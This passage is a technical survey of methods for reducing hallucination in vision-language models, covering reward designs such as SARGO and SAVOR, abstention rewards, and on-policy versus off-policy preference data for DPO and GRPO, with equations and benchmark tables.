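With the errors-only reward, the model named only about a fifth of the objects in the image. The F1 reward gave almost the same precision and kept nearly all of the object recall. Each result comes from a single training run, but the difference in recall is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

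The KL penalty evidently did not prevent the collapse. It offers little protection because short captions are not especially unusual for the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy answers a request for detail with a short caption 5% of the time. A policy that always did so would have a KL divergence of −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats, from the reference policy. At β = 0.04, the penalty would be 0.12. The reward would rise by about 0.25, because InstructBLIP's CHAIRi is 27.0% when the prompt asks for a detailed description and 2.4% when it asks for a short caption.

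A judge's overall score can also favour omission, even though a judge could in principle notice missing detail. When Li and colleagues used such scores as a baseline for ClaimDiff-RL, the training reward rose quickly while the captions became much shorter. Comparing captions claim by claim avoided the most severe shortening. DPO favours omission too. The four public DPO checkpoints that Lee tested had object recall between 65.1% and 76.2%, compared with 80.5% for the model they started from.

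### MOCHa: faithfulness plus adequacy

MOCHa is an early reward designed to prevent this. Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, combined a score for fidelity with one for adequacy, meaning whether a caption contains enough detail:

$$r=\tfrac12\,(1-2p_{\text{contra}})+\tfrac12\,r_{\text{adeq}}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

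A text-only model estimates $p_{\text{contra}}$, the probability that the caption contradicts a human-written one. The adequacy score $r_{\text{adeq}}$ measures how close the caption is in meaning to the human-written ones. The caption "There is something in the picture" contradicts nothing, so it would score well on fidelity but poorly on adequacy.

Ben-Kish and colleagues also trained with each score alone. Using only fidelity made the captions worse in general, and using only adequacy did not reduce hallucination. Intermediate weightings slightly improved both hallucination and general caption quality over the original model. For BLIP-Large, a captioning model, the hallucination rate on the researchers' own test of about 2,400 kinds of object fell from 19.2% to 18.3%, and CIDEr rose from 138.4 to 139.6. These captions were one sentence long, so they had less detail to lose than the long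 descriptions that current models write.

### SARGO's reward

MOCHa measures detail by similarity to human captions. *SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each response with the model's own description of the same image from before training. The frozen initial model generates one such reference response for each of 10,000 COCO images.

The reward starts with factuality. If *h* is the share of the object categories named in a response that are absent from the image, then

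$$f=1-0.7\,h-0.3\cdot\mathbb{1}[h>0].$$

The last term is a fixed penalty for inventing anything at all. Unlike CHAIRi, *h* counts each category only once.

The next part compares object recall *C* with the reference response's recall $C_0$. It measures a loss as a fraction of what the reference response named, and a gain as a fraction of what that response left out:

$$\Delta_-=\frac{\max(0,\,C_0-C)}{C_0},\qquad \Delta_+=\frac{\max(0,\,C-C_0)}{1-C_0}.$$

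Two penalties follow, one for recall and one for factuality:

$$d_{\text{rec}}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{\Delta_-}-\tfrac12\Delta_+,\qquad d_{\text{fact}}=1-(1-\Delta_-)\,f.$$

The square root makes the first lost object expensive. The factor $(1-\Delta_-)$, which Li and colleagues call a gate, reduces the credit for factuality when a response omits objects that the reference response had named. The full reward combines the penalties and multiplies the result by a quality factor *q*:

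$$r=q\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{fact}}^2+d_{\text{rec}}^2}{2}}\right).$$

If the reference response named three of the five objects in the image (a person, a dog, a frisbee, a bench and a bicycle), then $C_0$ = 0.6. Caption B ("A person with a dog") names two, so *C* = 0.4 and $\Delta_-$ = 1/3. It contains nothing invented, so *f* = 1. The penalties are then $d_{\text{rec}}$ = 0.79 and $d_{\text{fact}}$ = 0.33, and with *q* = 1 the reward is 0.39.

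| Objects named | Factuality alone (*f*) | SARGO's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Three real, one absent (caption A) | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Two real (caption B) | 1 | 0.39 |
| Three real | 1 | 0.65 |
| Four real | 1 | 0.82 |
| Four real, one absent | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Factuality alone ranks caption B above caption A and gives B the same score as a caption that names four real objects. SARGO's reward ranks A above B, despite A's invented car. An empty response would score zero.

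In the table, a caption with three real objects scores 0.65. Adding a fourth object raises the score to 0.82 if the object is real and lowers it to 0.51 if it is not, so naming it raises the expected reward only when it has more than a 43% chance of being real. The threshold would be 37.5% with an F1 reward, so SARGO encourages slightly more caution. But the fixed penalty applies only once, so the threshold falls to 29% after one invented object, and the reward then does less to discourage further ones.

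The quality factor depends on length and variety:

$$q=\left(1-\sqrt{\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{n}{0.35\,n_0}\Big)}\right)\left(1-\sqrt{1-\delta}\right),$$

where *n* and $n_0$ are the numbers of words in the response and the reference response. A response can be 65% shorter than the reference response before the length term reduces its reward, but below that the penalty is steep. At half the minimum length, only 29% of the reward remains.

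The variety score δ is 1 if the response repeats words and phrases no more than the reference response does. A δ of 0.9 removes about a third of the reward. Longer texts reuse more words, so this term probably also discourages responses much longer than the reference.

### SARGO's routing and token weights

SARGO then decides how much each token should contribute to the update. The policy scores its own response a second time with extra information in the prompt: the objects in the image, labels for the background and human captions. For each token, the method calculates

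$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where *z* is the extra information. If the captions mention no car, the word "car" should become less likely and have a ratio below 1. The method limits the ratio to between 1/3 and 3 and divides it by the geometric mean for the response, which gives a relative support score.

When a response has a positive advantage, SARGO multiplies each token's advantage by its support score, so well-supported words receive more reinforcement. When the advantage is negative, SARGO divides by the score instead, so the penalty falls mainly on poorly supported words. For example, if the geometric mean is 1, "car" at the lower limit receives three times the ordinary penalty, while a well-supported "dog" with a ratio of 1.5 receives two-thirds of it.

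The weights change the size of an update but never its direction, so an invented car in an otherwise good response still becomes more likely, though less so than the words around it. SCAPO, described in the previous section, would penalise the clause with the car regardless of the rest of the caption.

These weights matter only when factuality is the reason for the update, so SARGO calculates a second advantage from *f* alone and applies the weights only when both advantages have the same sign. For example, a group might contain only caption A, caption B and the caption with three real objects.

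| Response | Advantage from full reward | Advantage from factuality | Token weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption A | −0.05 | −1.41 | Penalise poorly supported words |
| Caption B | −1.20 | +0.71 | Equal for all tokens |
| Three real objects | +1.25 | +0.71 | Reinforce well-supported words |

Caption B scores badly because it leaves out the frisbee. That omission can't be traced to any word in the caption, so every token receives the same penalty. In this small group, the omission affects the update far more than the invented car, which has almost no effect.

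The loss is otherwise GRPO's clipped objective, and as printed it has no KL term. Training was short, however, because one pass through 10,000 images takes only about 156 batches with eight responses per image and 512 responses per batch. The reference policy still influences training through the reward, which measures length, variety and object recall against the reference policy's responses. In a much longer run, the reward alone might not prevent drift.

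### What each part of SARGO contributes

Li and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time while training Qwen3-VL-4B. Object HalBench and the reward both use COCO's categories, while AMBER's list of categories is longer.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | AMBER CHAIR | Object recall on AMBER | Object recall on Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| Full SARGO | 3.9% | 76.2% | 75.9% |
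| Without the quality factor | 1.7% | 58.0% | 72.7% |
| Without the recall penalty | 4.1% | 62.3% | 68.3% |
| Without the gate | 4.1% | 69.8% | 70.4% |
| Without factuality | 5.6% | 77.2% | 79.9% |

Without the quality factor, the model gave extremely short answers, which gave it by far the best CHAIR score in the table. Object recall fell by 18 points on AMBER but only 3 on Object HalBench, probably because the rest of the reward counts only COCO's categories, so the model learned to list those briefly and leave out everything else. The quality factor does not check this other content, but it leaves room for it by requiring a longer and more varied description.

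A comparison with ordinary GRPO on the same reward shows what the token weights and routing add.

| AMBER | CHAIR before | CHAIR, GRPO | CHAIR, SARGO | Object recall before | Object recall, GRPO | Object recall, SARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 8.0% | 7.2% | 3.9% | 74.2% | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.8% | 6.3% | 4.7% | 74.7% | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 6.8% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 68.7% | 69.5% | 70.2% |

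The reward alone largely prevented the loss of object recall, but with GRPO it reduced CHAIR only modestly. SARGO improved both measures on all three models. The gains also extend beyond lists of objects. When GPT-4o-mini checked descriptions against detailed annotations, it marked 34.5% of Qwen3-VL-4B's sentences as hallucinated before training, 25.2% after GRPO and 13.7% after SARGO.

This comparison tests finer credit assignment better than most in the previous section because both methods use the same reward. However, SARGO's token weights also draw on full human captions and background labels, so some of the gain may come from this extra information. Access to it is not enough by itself, because when Li and colleagues added a loss that pulled the GRPO policy towards the predictions it made when given this information, AMBER CHAIR on Qwen3-VL-4B rose to 9.6%, worse than before training.

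Weighting matters for both reinforcement and penalties. With the weights applied only to reinforcement, CHAIR on AMBER was 5.2% and object recall was 77.0%, so the weighted penalties removed many of the remaining hallucinated objects but slightly lowered recall. Ignoring the factuality advantage when choosing the weights raised CHAIR to 5.1%.

### When saying "I am not sure" pays

A model should sometimes say "I am not sure" instead of guessing, for example when a sign is too blurred to read. Rewarding only correct answers discourages such abstention, because only a guess has a chance of earning the reward. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that, in experiments with text-only models, a reward with only two values, for right and wrong, quickly drove abstention to almost zero, while adding a third value for abstention preserved it.

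Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −*w* and an abstention *a*. A model with probability *p* of being right should answer when

$$p-w(1-p)>a,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{a+w}{1+w}.$$

With the common choice of *w* = 1 and *a* = 0, the threshold is 50%, and raising *w*, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 3 moves it to 75%. Changing *a* also moves the threshold, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the basic reward for refusing each question to one minus the estimated chance of answering it correctly, so refusing has the higher expected reward when that chance is below 50%. Both studies used text-only models.

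Training can fail even when the rewards set a sensible threshold for abstaining. *KARL* (2026) found that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can make a text-only model abstain too much early in training and never recover. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, GRPO reinforces the abstentions, even on questions that the model could have learned to answer. Once every response in a group is an abstention, every advantage is zero. According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), the KL penalty can also become ineffective during such a collapse, so it may not reverse it.

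### SAVOR: rewarding calibrated confidence

SAVOR applies abstention to vision-language models. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, train a model to state its confidence in each answer and in particular phrases, such as those naming an object or a colour. After supervised training on about 50,000 examples of the format, the model learns through GRPO with a KL weight of 0.04 and the reward

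$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+R_{\text{cal}}+0.5\,R_{\text{abs}}+0.2\,R_{\text{span}}-0.05\,R_{\text{length}}.$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer to a closed question. The main part of $R_{\text{cal}}$ is the Brier penalty, $-(c-a)^2$, where *c* is the stated confidence and *a* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For a model that is right with probability *p*, its average is

$$-(c-p)^2-p(1-p),$$

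which is highest when *c* = *p*. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, and accuracy and calibration together then give it *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². This is never negative, so without $R_{\text{abs}}$ even a well-calibrated model would have no reason to abstain.

The abstention term depends on the other responses in the group. If fewer than 40% of the eight responses are correct, SAVOR treats the question as uncertain and gives "I am not sure." a weighted reward of 0.25. Otherwise, it penalises abstention by 0.15. If we ignore the small terms for phrases and length, and assume that the model outputs zero confidence when it abstains, then abstaining on an uncertain question gives a higher expected reward than answering when *p*² < 0.25, or *p* < 50%.

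In practice the threshold varies, because the reward for abstaining depends on the other responses in the group, which are not known in advance. If the other seven responses all attempt an answer, abstaining is rewarded only if at most three of them are correct, and this risk lowers the threshold to about 38%. If the other seven all abstain, the question counts as uncertain, assuming that abstentions count as incorrect, and the threshold returns to 50%. Above 50%, answering has the higher expected reward whatever the rest of the group does, which should protect questions that the model can usually answer from the collapse seen in *KARL*.

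The equal weights on accuracy and calibration are close to a limit. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* argues that correctness must carry more weight than calibration. With equal weights, raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 when only accuracy is rewarded. If calibration had twice the weight of accuracy and a model had a 25% chance of being right, the expected reward would be −0.125 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Ding and colleagues tried calibration weights from 0 to 2 and found that accuracy on POPE fell slightly when the weight was too large.

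$R_{\text{cal}}$ also includes a bonus for reducing the calibration error of the whole group. In the printed formula, this bonus is the same for all eight responses, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Yet Ding and colleagues report that removing it raised calibration error from 0.085 to 0.139. Either their code differs from the formula or something else caused the change.

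### SAVOR's results

The trained model crops the part of the image that received the most attention and tries again when its confidence is below 0.5. If its confidence is still below 0.5, it abstains. Ding and colleagues tested this with InternVL3-8B, measuring calibration by the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| InternVL3-8B | POPE F1 | AMBER F1 | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) | Calibration error |
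|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.2 | 71.5 | 3.65 | 0.175 |
| GRPO without calibration | 90.9 | 78.2 | 4.59 | 0.272 |
| SAVOR without the second look | 90.5 | 78.6 | 4.62 | 0.085 |
| Full SAVOR | 92.4 | 80.5 | 4.85 | 0.085 |

Ordinary GRPO made the model more accurate but also more overconfident, and SAVOR corrected the overconfidence. The stated confidence can also be used to filter answers. When the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence on POPE's adversarial questions were discarded, the error rate among the rest was 6.2% with SAVOR and 10.8% with GRPO.

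SAVOR's improvement in accuracy over GRPO comes almost entirely from the second look. Without it, SAVOR is slightly worse than GRPO on POPE and barely better on the other two tests. The reward therefore mainly teaches the model to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, which lets it use extra computation on difficult questions. The model needed the second look for 14.2% of prompts, and this increased response time by 16.5%.

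Removing the abstention reward lowered the MMHal-Bench score from 4.85 to 4.35 but hardly affected POPE. Ding and colleagues explain that "unknown" is the right answer to many MMHal-Bench questions. But abstaining is not always the best response to a false premise. If a model is asked about the rider of the parked motorcycle and detects that the seat is empty, it should answer that there is no rider.

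SAVOR's AMBER results are not comparable with SARGO's. SAVOR reduced CHAIR on Qwen3-VL-8B from 16.4% to 5.1%, and SARGO reduced it from 7.8% to 4.7%. The starting figures differ by a factor of two for nominally the same model, so the two groups must have prompted or scored it differently. Ding and colleagues also report an F1 score on AMBER instead of object recall, which makes it harder to tell how much the model left out.

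Abstaining from a whole answer is of little use in a long description, where only one object may be in doubt. SAVOR's $R_{\text{span}}$ instead applies the Brier penalty to individual phrases and averages the results. A phrase with a 50% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.25 before weighting, while a phrase the model is sure about has a penalty near zero. The term therefore gives the model a slight incentive to leave out doubtful objects instead of mentioning them with low confidence. A model can also express doubt by using a more general word, such as "vehicle" instead of "motorcycle". HFRU, covered in the section on guarantees for vision-language methods, rewards this.

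## Which training responses the reference policy can learn

A reward applies only to the responses used in training. In DPO, a person or another model may have written those responses. Yang and colleagues argue that a response the reference policy would almost never generate is a poor example for DPO, even if it is accurate.

Yang and colleagues call a response on-policy if the reference policy gives it more than some small probability, and off-policy otherwise. This threshold does not work for whole responses, because any one description is very unlikely, even if the model wrote it itself. If each token has a probability of 0.6, a particular 100-token description appears less than once in 10²² attempts. The average log-probability per token is a more useful measure, and they use it when they test their argument.

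### Three ways to build preference pairs

POVID and HALVA create rejected responses by inserting errors into true descriptions. The preferred response may well be on-policy, for instance if the model learned from it during earlier fine-tuning, but the inserted errors are not the model's own. If a model tends to hallucinate a fork with every plate of food and the rejected responses contain other mistakes, training does little to make the fork less likely.

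In a second group of methods, including RLHF-V, HA-DPO and HSA-DPO, a person or a stronger model corrects the policy's responses. The rejected responses therefore contain the policy's own errors. But the corrections may use words that the policy would hardly ever have generated, and Yang and colleagues doubt that DPO can teach it to produce such corrections.

RLAIF-V ranks the policy's own responses, so both responses in each preference pair are on-policy. This cannot correct errors that the model makes in every response. For example, if the model always calls a scooter a motorcycle, no pair contains the right word.

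| LLaVA-1.5-7B | How the method builds pairs | Samples | AMBER hallucination rate | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| POVID | Inserts errors | 17,000 | 34.3% | 51.3% |
| HALVA | Inserts errors | 21,500 | 32.2% | 53.0% |
| HA-DPO | Corrects the model's output | 6,000 | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| RLAIF-V | Ranks the model's outputs | 16,000 | 16.2% | 50.4% |

Yang and colleagues attribute RLAIF-V's lead to its on-policy pairs, but the methods also differ in their images, judges and amount of data, so the table only weakly supports this explanation. In a later comparison by Yu and colleagues, whose hallucination classifier appeared in the section on rewards, POVID scored 28.6% instead of 34.3%. Among the 13-billion-parameter models, HSA-DPO is a clear exception. It uses corrections by GPT-4 and GPT-4V, and its developers report that it reduced the hallucination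 rate from 31.8% to 13.4%, so corrections can evidently teach a model a great deal without special treatment.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces APASI, a method that inserts errors designed to resemble the model's own. APASI uses the model's description of an image as the preferred response. To make the rejected response, it replaces some sentences, more often the later ones, with sentences about an object that the model often mentions alongside those already named. The model writes these sentences without seeing the image, so they reflect its language habits.

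LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs on Object HalBench fell from 51.0% to 38.1% after training on 23,000 examples, and to 23.2% with 130,000. The training used no outside model or annotator. However, the method only ensures that the original description does not mention the inserted object. If the model overlooked a fork that is beside the plate, APASI could insert the fork and train the model not to mention it. The main results do not include object recall, which would reveal this kind of damage. The preferred response may also contain errors, and nothing in the pair discourages them.

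### The cost of an unlikely response

Yang and colleagues use the KL divergence to argue that DPO can never learn a strictly off-policy response. If the trained policy gives a response some fixed probability while the reference policy's probability for it approaches zero, the divergence approaches infinity.

That conclusion is too strong for a real language model, because its last layer is a softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. The KL penalty is therefore large but finite. In the earlier one-in-a-million example, a policy that always gave the rare faithful response would have a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference policy. If that response earns a reward of 1, the penalty exceeds the reward at β = 0.1, where it is 1.38, but not at β = 0.05, where it is 0.69. DPO does not calculate this penalty during training, and a later section covers proofs that DPO may fail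 to limit the divergence at all.

Their second argument concerns the DPO gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The factor σ sets the size of the update. Before training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so both values of $\hat r$ are zero and the factor is 0.5, however unlikely the preferred response is. The factor shrinks as training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Yang and colleagues argue that for an off-policy response it shrinks almost at once, while the response is still far too unlikely for the model to generate.

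How serious this is depends on how much the two responses differ. With β = 0.1, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.1 once the two log ratios differ by 22 nats. Suppose the responses differ in one word, "scooter" in the preferred response and "motorcycle" in the rejected one. The reference policy gives "scooter" a probability of one in a million, "motorcycle" 99% and all other words the remaining 1%. The DPO gradient raises the softmax input for "scooter" and lowers the one for "motorcycle" by equal amounts, so a difference of 22 means a change of 11 in each. The probability of "scooter" is then about 86%, so DPO has learned the word by the time the factor falls to 0.1.

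If someone wrote the preferred description from scratch, the same 22 nats could come from many words. If 20 words in each response contributed equally, each would account for 0.55 nats, and the probability of "scooter" would rise only to 1.7 in a million. The loss depends on the total change, so the model can satisfy the preference without learning the word that matters. This calculation assumes that each word's probability can change independently, which isn't true in a network with shared weights, but it suggests why small corrections are easier to learn from than complete rewrites.

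Yang and colleagues tested their argument on 200 responses that GPT-4V had heavily revised. Ordinary DPO barely changed the average log-probability of these revisions. On the revised text, the KL divergence between the DPO model and the original averaged 0.039 nats per token. When they fine-tuned the model on corrected responses before DPO, the divergence averaged 0.371, and it had already reached 0.276 before DPO began.

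Besides the KL term, a low learning rate may have helped keep the run without fine-tuning so close to the original model. The fine-tuning step used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times the rate in the DPO step that followed. The run without fine-tuning may have used the same low rate for DPO, which would have made its updates small.

### Fine-tuning first to change the reference policy

The remedy, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment followed by DPO), makes the model more likely to produce the corrections before DPO begins. The model answers prompts about a set of images. GPT-4V then scores each sentence for hallucination, notes whether an error came from misreading the image or from misusing language, and revises the faulty sentences as little as possible. The model is fine-tuned for two epochs on these revisions and on a second set of "ground-truth" responses. The fine-tuned model becomes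 both the starting point and the reference policy for DPO.

Changing the reference policy changes the optimum because the formula multiplies the new policy's probabilities instead of the original model's. If fine-tuning raises a faithful response's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, its probability at the optimum for β = 0.1 rises from 2.2% to 95.7%. But the KL penalty now measures distance from the fine-tuned model, so it no longer discourages the changes fine-tuning made. It also discourages reversing them, even where fine-tuning lost an ability or introduced an error.

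The DPO stage compares both the revised and the ground-truth responses with the model's original output. Yang and colleagues add two further terms. One uses partly masked images, as described in the next section, and the other helps keep the preferred response from becoming less likely than it was under the reference policy. Plain DPO allows this drop because it rewards the model only for making the preferred response more likely relative to the other one. Without the second term, the 7-billion-parameter model got stuck repeating words or sentences in 6.7% of its AMBER descriptions, compared with 0.6% under the full method.

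| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER hallucination rate | Object recall | CHAIRs on Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |

With 4,800 samples, adding the fine-tuning step nearly halved the hallucination rate after DPO. DPO without it still lowered the rate by 12.1 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model learns nothing from off-policy responses. One explanation is that the rejected responses are the model's own, so DPO can suppress its errors even if the model never learns the corrections.

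The table does not clearly show that fine-tuning makes DPO work better. DPO lowered the rate by 12.1 points in the original 7-billion-parameter model and by 11.6 in the fine-tuned one, so the effects of the two steps may just add together. The results for the 13-billion-parameter model are better evidence that it does. DPO alone lowered that model's rate by 4.3 points, from 31.8% to 27.5%, but DPO after fine-tuning lowered it by 8.6, from 21.4% to 12.8%.

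Fine-tuning alone removed a third of the hallucination and slightly raised object recall, but DPO after fine-tuning lowered recall by 4.9 points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the final model avoids uncertain claims and may omit ambiguous details. On POPE's adversarial questions, its precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6% while its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%, as one would expect from a model that answers yes less often.

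OPA-DPO does not beat RLAIF-V on every test. On MMHal-Bench, OPA-DPO hallucinated on 45% of questions and RLAIF-V on 38%, a difference of only about seven answers out of 96. OPA-DPO used 4,800 training samples to RLAIF-V's 16,000, but Yang and colleagues took their prompts from RLAIF-V's dataset and used its preferred responses as ground truth, so their method also benefits from feedback already collected for RLAIF-V.

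### Does a hallucinated word stay dominant?

Yu and colleagues offer a more formal argument against off-policy data. It concerns a single position in a response, where *h* is a hallucinated word that the model currently thinks most likely, *z* is the word in the training example and *c* is any other correct word. According to their theorem, one update towards *z* leaves

$$p_h^{\text{new}}-p_c^{\text{new}}\;\ge\;p_h-p_c\;\ge\;0,$$

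so that *h* remains more likely than *c*. They infer that a model's dominant hallucinations survive off-policy training.

Even if the theorem were correct, it would not support this conclusion, because it excludes *z*, the word that training is supposed to teach. The theorem also models ordinary fine-tuning on one word, whereas DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response too. If the model generated that response, it may contain *h*.

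The proof also contains a sign error. It assumes that training changes only the model's last layer, and derives the update

$$p_k^{\text{new}}=p_k-\eta\,p_k(p_k-f),\qquad f=\sum_j p_j^2-p_z,$$

for every word other than *z*, where η is the step size. Yu and colleagues correctly show that $p_h(p_h-f)$ is at least as large as $p_c(p_c-f)$. Since the update subtracts these quantities, the gap between *h* and *c* must shrink or stay the same, not grow.

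If *h*, *z* and *c* start at 60%, 30% and 10% and η is 0.1, one update changes them to 57.4%, 32.6% and 10.1%. The gap between *h* and *c* falls from 50 points to 47.3. After six updates, *z* overtakes *h*, the reversal that off-policy training supposedly cannot achieve. Off-policy training can also teach a word that starts at one in a million, but this takes much longer because each update changes a probability roughly in proportion to its size.

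### Choosing clean responses from the model's own

The experiments by Yu and colleagues provide better evidence for on-policy data than their theorem does. They sample five responses to each prompt. A classifier built from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL then estimates the probability that each response hallucinates, given the image, the question and a correct answer. If at least one response scores below 50% and at least one scores 50% or higher, they use the lowest-scoring response as the preferred one and the highest-scoring as the rejected one. Otherwise, they drop the prompt.

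DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, labelled 8,400 of LLaVA's responses to train the classifier. It was given a list of the objects in each image and a reference answer, but not the image itself. The classifier matched DeepSeek-V3's labels on 90% of held-out examples, so it may also have learned DeepSeek-V3's mistakes, such as treating a real but unlisted object as invented.

Training has two rounds. The first is off-policy and pairs the ground-truth answer, as the preferred response, with a hallucinated response from the model. The second uses pairs chosen by the classifier. Yu and colleagues then tested the second round with the standard DPO loss, changing one thing at a time.

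| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIRs on Object HalBench | Hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.0% | 61% |
| After the first round | 48.7% | 50% |
| Second round, on-policy | 13.7% | 34% |
| Second round, ground truth as preferred response | 24.3% | 48% |
| Second round, no prompts dropped | 19.0% | 65% |

The comparison between on-policy and ground-truth responses is unusually well controlled because only the preferred response changes. On 300 images, the difference in CHAIRs amounts to 32 descriptions. The comparison does not establish why on-policy responses work better, because ground-truth answers also differ from the model's own in length and style, and the model may learn those differences instead during DPO.

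Dropping prompts also matters. When no prompts were dropped, the dataset nearly doubled in size, but the model hallucinated on more MMHal-Bench questions than before any training. In some of the added pairs, the preferred response contained hallucinations, and in others the rejected response contained none.

The full method also gives more weight to pairs that are hard for the model to separate. A pair whose two values of $\hat r$ are equal counts twice as much as one at either extreme. This weighting lowered CHAIRs from 13.7% to 12.3%, a difference of four descriptions. On AMBER, the final model hallucinated in 13.6% of responses, with an object recall of 48.6%. In the same comparison, OPA-DPO hallucinated in 11.4% of responses, with a recall of 45.5%, so neither is better on both measures.

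Yu and colleagues use the off-policy first round to make the model write longer responses. The responses do get longer, so off-policy data can change what the model writes. They also add an ordinary likelihood term to the loss in that round, which makes it partly a fine-tuning step like the one in OPA-DPO.

Dropped prompts limit what a model can learn from on-policy data. If a model hallucinates 90% of the time on some prompt, all five samples contain a hallucination 59% of the time, assuming independence, and provide no training signal.

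### Pairs from altered images

In *P2-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) obtain better and worse responses from the same model by changing its visual input. They observe that a model often attends to the right part of an image but still answers wrongly. Such a model might answer correctly with a clearer view, so no outside expert would be needed to supply the better response.

P²-DPO builds two kinds of preference pair. For the first, it uses the model's attention to locate the image region most relevant to the prompt. The model generates the preferred response from the original image and an enlarged crop of this region, and the rejected response from an image in which the region is partly erased. DPO then trains the model to favour the preferred response when given only the original image.

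The second kind uses visual noise. The rejected response is the model's response to a noisy image. To produce the preferred response, the method runs the model on both the clean and the noisy image and, at each token, favours words that the clean image makes more likely. DPO then trains the model on this pair with the noisy image as input. A filter removes pairs in which either response is unnatural or the two responses' log-probabilities differ too much or too little.

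The preferred responses in these pairs come from a different input or a modified way of choosing words, so the model may rarely give them when it sees the image used in training. Zhang and colleagues are therefore not quite right to call the pairs on-policy by definition on the grounds that the model wrote everything. They measured how well each pair suits the base model, where negative values indicate a poor fit. The average was 12 for the crop pairs, −59 for RLHF-V's human corrections and 46 for the noise pairs, although 44% of the noise pairs had negative values.

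*P2-DPO* makes a theoretical argument similar to that of Yang and colleagues, but with an extra mistake. It claims that $\hat r_w$ becomes infinite as the reference probability approaches zero, which would remove the gradient. But at the start of training the policy gives the response the same tiny probability as the reference does, so the ratio is 1 and $\hat r_w$ is zero.

| AMBER hallucination rate | Before training | DPO on RLHF-V's corrections | P²-DPO |
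|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4% | 34.5% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.1% | 39.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0% | 29.3% | 24.9% |

P²-DPO did better than human corrections on the same prompts for all three models, though only slightly for the smallest. The ablation study reports the LLaVA result as 29.3% instead of 26.7%, with no explanation. Neither set of results includes object recall.

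P²-DPO also improved LLaVA much less than OPA-DPO or the classifier method did, both of which brought the rate below 14%. The training data differ, but a plausible reason is that nobody checks P²-DPO's preferred responses. Being on-policy makes these responses easier to learn but doesn't make them more accurate. An enlarged crop helps with a blurred sign, but if the model calls a scooter a motorcycle at any size, the preferred response repeats the mistake.

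### When every sampled answer is wrong

Yang and colleagues suggest that off-policy responses are a problem only for DPO, because PPO samples from the policy as it trains. But GRPO has a related problem, because its advantages are all zero when all eight sampled answers are wrong.

Zhuang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPO*, measured how often this happens with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They sorted questions by semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. If a share $P_k$ of the answers has meaning *k*, the semantic entropy is

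$$H_s=-\sum_k P_k\log P_k.$$

Entropy is zero when all eight answers have the same meaning and reaches its maximum of 2.08 when all eight differ in meaning. The share of groups containing only wrong answers was 12% in the tenth of questions with the lowest entropy and 63% in the tenth with the highest.

When the entropy is above a threshold, which starts at 0.8, DEEPO gives the model the beginning of a worked solution written by another model and taken from the Video-R1 dataset. This prefix covers at most half of the reasoning, and less when the entropy is lower. For example, if the eight answers split five, two and one among three meanings, the entropy is 0.90 and the prefix covers about 22% of the reasoning. A separate check discards any prefix that gives away the answer.

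The policy then completes the solution, and its answer joins the other eight. If only this answer is correct, its advantage is 2.83 and each wrong answer's is −0.35, so the group now provides a training signal. Among questions that triggered a prefix, 48% had started with only wrong answers, and the prefix led to a correct answer in 60% of those cases.

In DEEPO, GRPO updates only the tokens that the policy wrote itself. A small supervised loss trains the policy on the prefix, which comes from an expert solution, and weights each token by $p(1-p)$, where *p* is the token's current probability. This weight is greatest when *p* is 50% and almost zero for a one-in-a-million token. The policy therefore learns mainly the parts of the expert solution that it might already have written.

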